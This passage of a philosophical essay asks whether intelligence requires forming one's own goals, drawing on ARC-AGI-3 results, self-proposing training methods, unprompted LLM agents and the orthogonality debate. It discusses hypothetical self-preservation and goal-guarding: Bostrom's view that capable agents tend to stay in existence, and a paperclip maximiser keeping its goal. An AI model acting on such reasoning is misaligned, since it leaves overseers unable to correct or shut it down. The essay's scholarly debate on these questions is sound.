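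Empowerment can also lead an agent to a state that a person might have chosen as a goal. In 2011 Tobias Jung, Polani and Peter Stone showed that a simulated pendulum controlled by empowerment swings itself up and balances, although nobody had rewarded it for being upright. The upright position scores higher on empowerment because the pendulum can fall from there in either direction, whereas it can do much less with a weak motor when it hangs straight down.

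But an agent with no other drive never uses the options it collects. On open floor it has 2 bits in every direction, so the formula ranks no square above another.

### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a test from François Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation in which AI systems play unfamiliar games without instructions and must find out what counts as winning. The test has 135 games, each played on a grid of 64 by 64 squares. The player has up to five keys, an undo action and sometimes a pointer, and the game waits for each move. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, including conventions such as green for "go". Each game starts with an easy level that shows how it works, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers also required that a million steps of random play fail to solve the later levels, so that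 nobody could win them by luck.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation considered using it only if at least two of them completed every level on their first attempt. The claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore means only that at least two of the ten people solved each one. A typical attempt took about seven minutes.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each completed level, it is roughly

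(actions the human baseline needed ÷ actions the AI needed)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 scores 25 per cent for the level, and one that takes 100 scores 1 per cent. A low score can therefore mean that the system lost or that it won very inefficiently.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a top score of 0.37 per cent. After the Foundation revised the scores in April, the best of the release models scored 0.50 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives the next models similarly low scores of 0.43 and 0.18 per cent. Scores then rose very quickly.

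| 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March release, as rescored in April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September, Standard harness | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| September, Provider Adapter harness | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% |

A *harness* is the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the two September harnesses differ in what the model can keep from one move to the next. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, keeps only the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses earlier parts of a long game so the model can still use them. The top scores come from different settings for how hard the model thinks. At the highest setting, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 98.6 per cent with the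 other.

OpenAI argued for these features before Astra came out, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game it describes, no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six with the two settings on. According to The Decoder, that model lost its reasoning after every action in the official tests. A person who kept forgetting the reasons for their moves would also struggle to work out the aim of a game. The Standard score is the fairer comparison between companies, but the Provider Adapter score is probably a better guide to whether Astra can discover a hidden aim. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels.

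### Whether the players find goals

Some of the improvement may come from familiarity with this kind of game. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the test's format became public, though this doesn't show that it was trained on the actual games. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor. In one game built from common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older model. Someone who has played hundreds of puzzle games can also guess the goal of a new one, but that is closer to recognising a goal than to discovering one.

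There is also some disagreement about what makes the games hard. *DiG-bench* (2026), which introduces another set of games with hidden rules, says that part of the difficulty of ARC-AGI-3 is perceptual and that the ideas behind the ARC-AGI-3 games are simpler than those behind its own. The Foundation would reply that perception can't be the main obstacle. With a harness researchers had built using a few of the games, Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one game but stayed at 0 on another. It could evidently see the first game well enough once it had a suitable strategy.

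The paper *ARC-AGI-3* lists goal-setting among the abilities the test measures, and says a player must decide what to aim for from its "own intrinsic drive and environmental cues". But in the original official tests, every model's prompt included the words "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and the human players received $5 for each game they completed. Both the models and the humans therefore began with a goal. They had to find a target, the arrangement of coloured squares that would satisfy that goal, and a route to it. ARC Prize's September description of goal-setting as identifying target states from infrequent rewards is closer to what the test measures. It also says that the games have closed-ended goals and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

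Before the release, the Foundation held a competition on an early version of the games. The winner, StochasticGoose, was a fairly small network that learned which actions were likely to change the picture. It searched for a win by trying those actions, and scored 12.58 per cent on the hidden games. Like novelty search, it followed a rule that contained no description of winning. Astra instead wrote compact notes on how each game worked and planned from them. But the games' designers had decided what counted as a win for both systems.

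### Programs that set their own tasks

A program can also write its own tasks. In 2025 Andrew Zhao and colleagues published a method called Absolute Zero, in which a language model invents small problems about computer programs, such as working out what a piece of code will print, and then tries to solve them. A computer checks each answer by running the code, so nobody has to mark the answers.

The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds. If the solver always fails, the proposer gets nothing. Otherwise it gets 1 minus the solver's success rate. Suppose the solver tries each of four problems eight times:

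| Correct answers out of 8 | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|
| 8 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| 6 | 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 |
| 0 | 0 |

The proposer therefore does best with problems that the solver can barely solve. As the solver improves, these problems become too easy and the proposer has to find harder ones. Zhao and colleagues reported that a model trained this way scored higher on average on standard coding and mathematics tests than similar models trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people.

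Nobody specified the individual problems. The proposer finds them, and each one gives the solver a new goal with a definite answer. But people decided that a good problem is one of the right difficulty, and the proposer searches by that standard, so it could never set an easy problem for the beauty of its answer.

This arrangement may satisfy some defenders of the goal-achieving view, since a system that keeps giving itself useful work needs much less direction than one that waits for instructions. It also weakens premise 3 if "goals" means particular tasks. When Nachkov and colleagues told their agent to propose its own tasks, it mostly produced common programming exercises, but in Absolute Zero the reward for difficulty keeps pushing the proposer beyond tasks the solver can already do easily.

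### Language models with nothing to do

The programs discussed so far all have a score. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, studied language models that had neither a score nor a task. Language models normally respond to a request and stop, so he built software that gave each agent a lasting memory and fed its output back to it, which let it keep reasoning and acting. He ran it 18 times with six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google.

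The agents fell into three patterns. Some produced projects that continued over many cycles, others methodically investigated their own thinking, and others developed theories about what they were. Some models followed the same pattern in every run.

This is a better example of forming a goal than the mazes or games, because nobody had decided what would count as success. An agent that starts a long project must in some way treat one outcome as better than another. The agents on the simulated island had no score either, but the file that described them as curious and easily bored may have made them more likely to look for something to do.

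But if a model behaves the same way every time, that behaviour probably comes from its training and not from anything the agent worked out during the run. Companies train their models to be helpful, to finish tasks and to discuss their own nature in certain ways, so a model with no instructions may fall back on what its training encouraged most. The 18 runs were spread over six models, and about three runs per model is too few to show how varied their choices could be. Szeider also asked models to assess these behaviours, and they showed stable biases that differed between models. An agent's account of what it was trying to do may therefore be unreliable evidence of whether it had a goal.

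Training influenced Szeider's agents, but that doesn't show that they lack aims. Two terriers with nothing to do may both dig up the lawn because people bred terriers to dig. We would still say that each wanted to dig, even if neither came up with the idea itself. Szeider's agents may have aims in much the same sense. His experiment doesn't show an agent arriving at an aim that its history made unlikely, which would be much stronger evidence that it had formed a goal.

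### Whether exploration rules are goals in disguise

An obvious objection is that every program with a score had a goal. The designers replaced "reach the exit" with "do something new", "be surprised" or "keep your options open". Lehman and Stanley say that novelty search "explicitly maximizes novelty", so its objective function is novelty rather than closeness to the exit.

Under Legg and Hutter's measure, novelty could be just another reward. This reward depends on what happened before, because a spot becomes less novel each time a robot ends up there. As with the robot in the two rooms, we can handle this by including a record of the past, here the archive, in what the agent observes. The objection is therefore correct about how these programs work.

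The usual reply is that animals are no different, because evolution chose their criteria. A rat didn't choose to be curious, just as it didn't choose to get hungry. If a built-in drive means that a program hasn't really found a goal of its own, then animals haven't either. Someone who uses the objection to defend premise 3 would have to give up much of premise 1, that animals find some of their goals on the way.

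A defender of premise 1 might answer that animals have many drives, which often conflict. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency* suggests that the hardest thing to understand about animal agency may be how competing objectives work together to produce behaviour. A hungry fox that smells food near a dog has to balance hunger against fear. No single drive determines what it does, so perhaps its goal comes from the fox itself and not from any criterion that evolution supplied. But a programmer can also give a program several conflicting rewards and a rule for balancing them. The two cases are alike if the fox inherited its rule for balancing drives, and if it learned how to balance them instead, a program might learn that too.

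Some researchers have tried to give programs only what evolution gave organisms. In Tierra, a system from the early 1990s, programs copy themselves and compete for resources on a virtual computer. Nobody scores them, and those that copy themselves successfully become more common. Parasites appeared that exploited other programs, and their hosts then became immune. In PolyWorld, simulated creatures with bodies had only to survive, and they began to flock and forage without being instructed to. But Lehman and Stanley reported in 2011 that Tierra and similar systems all struggled to keep producing anything new, and that innovation in PolyWorld also seemed to slow down. It is hard to describe these systems as pursuing a disguised goal, since their designers didn't write one, but they achieved far less than evolution has on Earth.

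The reply about evolution shows that a criterion supplied from outside doesn't by itself separate programs from animals, but it doesn't show that the programs form goals. To judge that, it would help to know whether an agent can change its criterion as well as the things it pursues. Someone might spend years collecting rare stamps, decide that rarity was a silly thing to care about, and give the collection away. Novelty search can't come to prefer a familiar corner of the maze, and an empowered agent can't decide that it has enough options. It isn't clear that a rat can change its criterion either, and the stamp collector may be following a deeper one, such as wanting to feel that their time is well spent.

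Language-model agents are the hardest to classify, because no score guides them while they run. One test, also worth trying with a crow, would be to let the agent choose a project, give it time to make progress, and see whether it ever abandons the project because it no longer thinks the result is worth having. The agent would have to do this without prompting, and in a way that its training made unlikely.

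## Whether choosing goals is part of intelligence

Premise 4 of the goal-seeking argument is that intelligence requires finding goals. Few people would object if this only meant finding targets, since the Legg–Hutter measure already gives higher scores to agents that can work out what earns reward in an unfamiliar setting. The two views conflict if it means that an intelligent thing must be able to form goals, and so decide for itself what counts as success.

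Philosophers usually discuss this in terms of final and instrumental goals. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. A woman might learn Portuguese to get a job in Lisbon, and want the job so that she can live near her grandchildren. Philosophers generally agree that intelligence helps her choose the language and the job, but they disagree about whether it also has anything to do with wanting to be near her grandchildren.

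### Hume and the orthogonality thesis

David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, thought that beliefs can't motivate anyone to act without a desire. Believing that it is raining makes someone take an umbrella only if they want to stay dry. If Hume was right, thinking harder can improve our beliefs about the results of our actions, but it can't give us a final goal.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) proposes the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles. On a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, nearly every point would represent a possible agent. One of them would be a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

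The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people start from this modest claim but end up assuming a stronger one, and so overestimate the chance that AI will be hostile.

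The thesis can hold even if Hume was wrong. Suppose that anyone who truly believes cruelty is wrong feels some motivation to avoid it. Bostrom points out that an intelligent agent might have a desire that overrides this motivation, or might never acquire the belief, however intelligent it became. *Arguing orthogonality published form* defends a narrower version of the thesis, starting from the claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. One of its examples is AIXI, which only maximises whatever reward it receives. This example is unlikely to persuade someone who holds the goal-seeking view, because the dispute is about whether such a system counts as intelligent.

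### Why leave ends out of the definition?

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. He defines it this way mainly because he wants to predict what different systems would do. A burglar who plans well will probably get into the house whether or not his aims are reasonable, and calling him unintelligent does not make the homeowner safer.

Bostrom also distinguishes intelligence from rationality, because some philosophers think rationality applies to ends as well as means. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future in the normal way, except that he never cares what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. This man would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this was irrational, and Bostrom takes no position on that. But the man could be excellent at planning, and might schedule all his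 dental surgery for Tuesdays. He could therefore be intelligent in the instrumental sense even if his preferences are irrational.

Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, reject this separation. They say that a machine with sophisticated means to pointless ends isn't really intelligent, even if people want those ends, and that machines should reason about which ends are good. Their requirement is stronger than premise 4, because a machine could form its own goals and still choose pointless ones. Applied to people, it also awkwardly implies that a poisoner who outwits the police for thirty years isn't really intelligent. We could call the poisoner cunning instead, but that wouldn't change the behaviour the police have to plan for.

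### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that "intelligence" has two senses, and that a well-known argument about the dangers of AI depends on confusing them. According to that argument, superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goals, so superintelligent AI could bring about the end of humanity. They object as follows:

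1. The claim about losing control concerns *general* intelligence, which is what humans have, only more of it.
2. The orthogonality thesis concerns *instrumental* intelligence, which is the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal.
3. Humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revision, so an agent with much greater general intelligence should be able to do this too.
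4. If the machine has only instrumental intelligence, it isn't clear how it would become dangerous. A program that plays Go superbly has no information about anything beyond the board.
5. So no single sense of "intelligence" makes both premises true.

If they are right about step 3, something like premise 4 is true of general intelligence. They illustrate the difference with a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, and a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes. The general may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. But this example doesn't help them much, because her goal is still to win the war and she changes only the means.

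Müller and Cannon give a better example, in which an adult playing chess with a young child lets the child win because the point is for both of them to enjoy the game. An instrumentalist could reply that enjoyment was the adult's goal from the start. Even so, the adult had to look beyond the rules of chess to see that winning didn't matter. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine could see that it won't win at Go if someone turns it off, but not that keeping a promise is better than breaking it.

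In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) answers that the machine could consider both thoughts but would accept only one. Intelligence also helps an agent avoid false beliefs, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. For a machine that cares only about winning at Go, "better" means "leading to more wins". If keeping a promise doesn't affect the number of wins, then by that standard it is no better than breaking the promise.

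### How an agent would judge a new goal

Häggström accepts that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal, but he expects it to keep that goal in most situations. Take the case of a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and that is considering protecting forests instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips each would lead to. If, to use invented numbers, keeping its goal would lead to a million paperclips and switching would lead to a thousand, the machine would keep its goal.

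The same reasoning can also lead the paperclip maximiser to change its goal. In another of Bostrom's examples, a more powerful machine threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser changes its goal to protecting ecosystems. If the maximiser agrees, the other machine will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser agrees because this leads to more paperclips. Bostrom also gives less dramatic reasons for changing a final goal. An agent might make keeping its word a final goal so that others will trust it, or drop a part of its goals that it almost never uses because storing it uses too many resources.

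The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't simply realise that protecting ecosystems is a worthier goal. Häggström replied that if it did, its goal could never have been just to maximise paperclips, and must have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This makes the claim hard to test, because whenever an agent gives up its final goal after reflecting on it, we can say it had a deeper one all along. We can do this with any behaviour, just as we can invent a utility function that gives the top score to whatever an agent does.

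Häggström's explanation of human behaviour is also open to dispute. He suggests that people are flexible about their goals because they are confused about what they want, so they try one aim after another until something feels right. This is close to what Dreyfus called creative discovery, except that Dreyfus thought the person had no settled goal to be confused about. Häggström leaves open whether people have final goals at all. If they don't, they may acquire one by trying things out, and it would be wrong to treat this as a failure to see a goal that was already there.

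He admits that his reasoning would mostly fail if three disputed claims about morality were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and that discovering them would compel the agent to act on them. He doubts that all three are true but doesn't rule it out. If they were, the orthogonality thesis would be false, since enough intelligence would lead every agent to the same goal. This would give only limited support to the goal-seeking view, because moral truths would already determine what counts as success. The agent would be discovering that standard, as it might discover a fact about physics, rather than forming a goal.

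### When learning changes a goal

Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, thinks learning about the world could change an agent's final goal, because an agent has to understand a goal in terms of what it believes. Chemists once thought that burning things released a substance called phlogiston. Suppose a factory owner of that time left instructions to keep the phlogiston in the air as low as possible. Phlogiston doesn't exist, so we could either abandon the task or ask what the owner would have wanted if he had known modern chemistry. He might have wanted less smoke or more oxygen.

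Even the paperclip maximiser might face a question like this. Totschnig cites the philosopher Steve Petersen, who asks whether something shaped like a paperclip is still a paperclip when there is no paper left and nobody to clip it. A maximiser that decided it was not a paperclip would have a reason not to turn the whole world into such objects.

Instrumentalists can reply that the goal is still to make paperclips, and that the machine has only learned more about what this involves. That seems right for many cases. A gardener who learns that a tomato is botanically a berry hasn't acquired a new aim. But the instruction about phlogiston leaves open whether to reduce smoke or increase oxygen, and the owner may never have had a preference. An agent that pursues either has to decide part of the goal for itself. This is one of the more convincing examples of how ordinary learning could lead an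 agent to form a goal.

Totschnig also has an argument, which he considers incontrovertible, about whether the agent would accept its goal as valid. He argues that an agent with a general understanding of the world would understand what goals are, including that a goal has force only because it serves some value. It would therefore adopt only goals that served values it recognised. But an agent could understand a standard without being moved by it, just as an anthropologist can explain what a taboo forbids and why people observe it without feeling bound by it. An instrumentalist will add that justification has to stop somewhere, and that the value where it stops is the final goal.

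Totschnig expects the agent to revise its goal whatever the source of values turns out to be, even if values come only from the agent's own will. In that case it is hard to see why it would, because if the agent already wants paperclips more than anything else, its own will gives it a reason to keep making them.

He is also difficult to cite in support of using premise 4 to show that algorithms cannot be intelligent, because he argues that a machine *could* decide on its own goals. If he is right, premise 3 is doubtful.

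### Is independence from goals only an ideal?

According to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence could serve any goal. In *The Value Alignment Problem*, a self-published essay, Bruiger (2021) argues that this is a human ideal, not a fact about living things. We know intelligence from organisms, whose abilities serve their survival. Humans can also take up aims that have little to do with survival, such as collecting stamps, which makes it seem as though an intelligent being could have any goal, but he thinks bodily needs still largely motivate people. In a companion essay, *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, Bruiger (2021) adds that finding problems worth solving is a different skill from solving them, and that a tool's intelligence belongs to whoever designed or uses it.

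An instrumentalist can accept all of this about organisms without accepting that it must also apply to machines, just as aeroplanes fly without the feathers that birds use. Bruiger considers this comparison and answers that people build aeroplanes to get from place to place, so flight still serves the needs of living things. That explains why people build aeroplanes, but an aeroplane's ability to fly doesn't depend on anyone wanting to travel.

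Like Jaeger, he thinks that only something that makes and maintains itself can be a true agent. He adds that such an agent has only one final goal, its own existence, and that it makes little sense to think it could alter a final goal. This undermines premise 4. If every organism has the same unalterable final goal, no organism ever forms a new final goal, and premise 4 would imply that no animal is intelligent. He could reply that forming instrumental goals is enough, but instrumentalists already count that as part of intelligence.

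Bruiger makes one claim that experiments could test. He says that a program such as Deep Blue would not try to preserve itself in order to win at chess unless somebody told it to, because it has no goals of its own. Bostrom expects sufficiently intelligent agents with almost any final goal to try to stay in existence, since that usually helps them achieve it. The curious program that played Super Mario Bros. learned to keep Mario alive as a means to something else, but it wasn't protecting itself, because it kept running when Mario died.

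### Success without intelligence

People can do well for reasons that have nothing to do with intelligence. Guan's student thesis, *Is AI intelligent because of its instrumental rationality?*, gives the example of Mary, who knows nothing about investment but refuses to sell her house because she loves it. House prices rise, and she gets a better return than a talented entrepreneur. If her goal was to make a good investment, she achieved it, but not through intelligence.

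One reply is that Mary was lucky once, and that we should judge her by how she would do in many different situations. That is why Legg and Hutter add up an agent's results over a wide range of environments. Guan anticipates this reply and argues that an agent could conceivably do well across that range without learning what causes what. It isn't clear that we would notice anything missing in such an agent, since it would have to cope with broken tools and misleading advice just as well as someone who understood causes.

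Guan proposes that intelligence is the ability to adapt one's motivations. A motivation, in this sense, produces an action and comes with an expectation of what the action will be. When the action and the expectation don't match, an intelligent agent changes one or the other, or finds a new way of acting. For example, a singer aims for the note C but hears herself sing B. She adjusts her voice until she reaches C, and can then sing either note when she wants to.

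This describes learning well, but the singer wanted to sing C all along, so it doesn't show that intelligence involves choosing ends. It would show this if she decided that B sounded better and made that her aim, and Guan does allow an agent to change what it expects to fit what it did. But there has to be some limit on this, because an archer who paints a target around wherever the arrow lands will never miss, and nobody would call that intelligent. To say when a change of aim is an improvement, we seem to need a further standard, and an instrumentalist will say that this standard was the real goal.

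### A middle position

In *Agency and Intentionality*, the psychologist Michael Tomasello (2025) starts from the fact that evolution cannot prepare organisms for every situation they might meet. Some organisms have instead evolved to work as feedback control systems. They pursue goals, decide how best to pursue them in the situation, and check whether their actions are working. In *The Evolution of Agency*, Tomasello distinguishes four types of agency among our ancestors. He calls the agency of the first vertebrates goal-directed and that of the first mammals intentional. Early apes added a rational kind, and early humans a kind that they shared with one another.

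In *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, Tomasello (2025) suggested that people who want AI to be more human-like could learn from this sequence. He describes each stage as a different architecture for agency, and says humans went on to coordinate shared agency through language. This seems to imply that artificial agents lack some of this organisation. If so, scoring better on more kinds of task might not make them much more like animals, but engineers could try to build the missing parts. This puts him between instrumentalists, who care mainly about what an agent can achieve, and Jaeger, who thinks an agent has to make itself.

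His account doesn't settle whether premise 4 is true. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) describes agency as central to the development of intelligence in both natural and artificial systems, but agency could be central to that development without being part of the definition of intelligence. Similarly, practice is central to becoming a good pianist, but someone who could play just as well without having practiced would still be a good pianist.

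### Five hard cases

The table shows what the two views imply about the same five cases.

| Case | Goal-achieving view | Goal-seeking view |
|---|---|---|
| A chess program | Very capable at one task, so not very intelligent overall | Not intelligent, because people decided that it should try to win |
| A thermostat | Barely intelligent, if at all | Not intelligent, because someone else sets the dial |
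| A person who carries out orders brilliantly | Highly intelligent | Intelligent if the person could also form goals, which obedience alone doesn't show |
| A tireless maximiser of one trivial thing | Highly intelligent if it can reach its goal in many different settings | Not intelligent if it could never reconsider its goal |
| An explorer with no aim | Intelligent if she would do well once she had a goal | Intelligent if she can come to have aims of her own, which wandering alone doesn't show |

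A person who carries out orders is a difficult case for the goal-seeking view only if we judge her by a single performance. An aide who organises a flawless evacuation on her commander's orders may spend her evenings writing an opera, a goal she chose herself. Intelligence is an ability, and she still has it while she is following orders.

Definitions of intelligence as achieving goals can give different results for a machine like the maximiser, which has a fixed goal of its own. Bostrom would judge a sand-counting machine by how well it plans and carries out its counting. The Legg–Hutter formula rests on the assumption that an agent will pursue whatever reward its environment offers. It would probably give the same machine a low score, however well it planned, because the machine would ignore any reward that didn't help it count sand.

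The explorer is the hardest to judge. Suppose she has a free day in an unfamiliar town and nothing she wants to do there. On the goal-achieving view, we can't score her day, but we can still ask how quickly she would find a dentist if she broke a tooth. On the goal-seeking view, we have to distinguish her from someone who is drifting. If she becomes fascinated by the town's drainpipes and sets out to draw them all, she has formed a goal, but if she goes home without having wanted anything, her walk gives us no evidence either way.

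### Which disagreements are about words

The disagreement about the chess program and the thermostat is almost entirely about words. Both sides expect the chess program to play well and never to wonder whether chess is worth playing. They disagree about whether to call its skill intelligence, which no experiment could settle. The same is true of the aide, since reaching goals and forming them are both real abilities whatever we call them.

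Whether the ability to choose goals comes with the ability to achieve them is a factual question. If becoming better at reaching goals in many different settings also makes an agent more likely to question its final goal, the orthogonality thesis is a poor guide to what capable agents will do, even if it is right about what is possible. Totschnig thinks a general AI may well revise its original goal as it learns. Häggström expects it to keep its final goal except in special cases, such as bargaining with a more powerful agent.

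One could test whether choosing goals is part of intelligence by giving agents of different abilities the same trivial goal, such as counting grains of sand, and seeing whether the more capable ones abandon it more often. The researchers would have to state each agent's final goal beforehand, or they could explain away any change by inventing a deeper goal afterwards. They would also need to know what other goals the agents had learned, because a language model that stops counting sand to do something useful may only be following its training to be helpful.

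Stuart Armstrong, who has defended the orthogonality thesis, suggested to Häggström that we think about where agents' goals would end up if the agents kept revising them. Agents could settle on almost any goal if the orthogonality thesis is right, but would all settle on the same one if intelligence leads to a single true morality. They could also settle on one of a limited number of goals, depending on where they start. Researchers could start many agents with different goals and see how many goals remained after the agents had reflected for a long time. But if the agents had all learned from the same human writing, they might agree for that reason alone.
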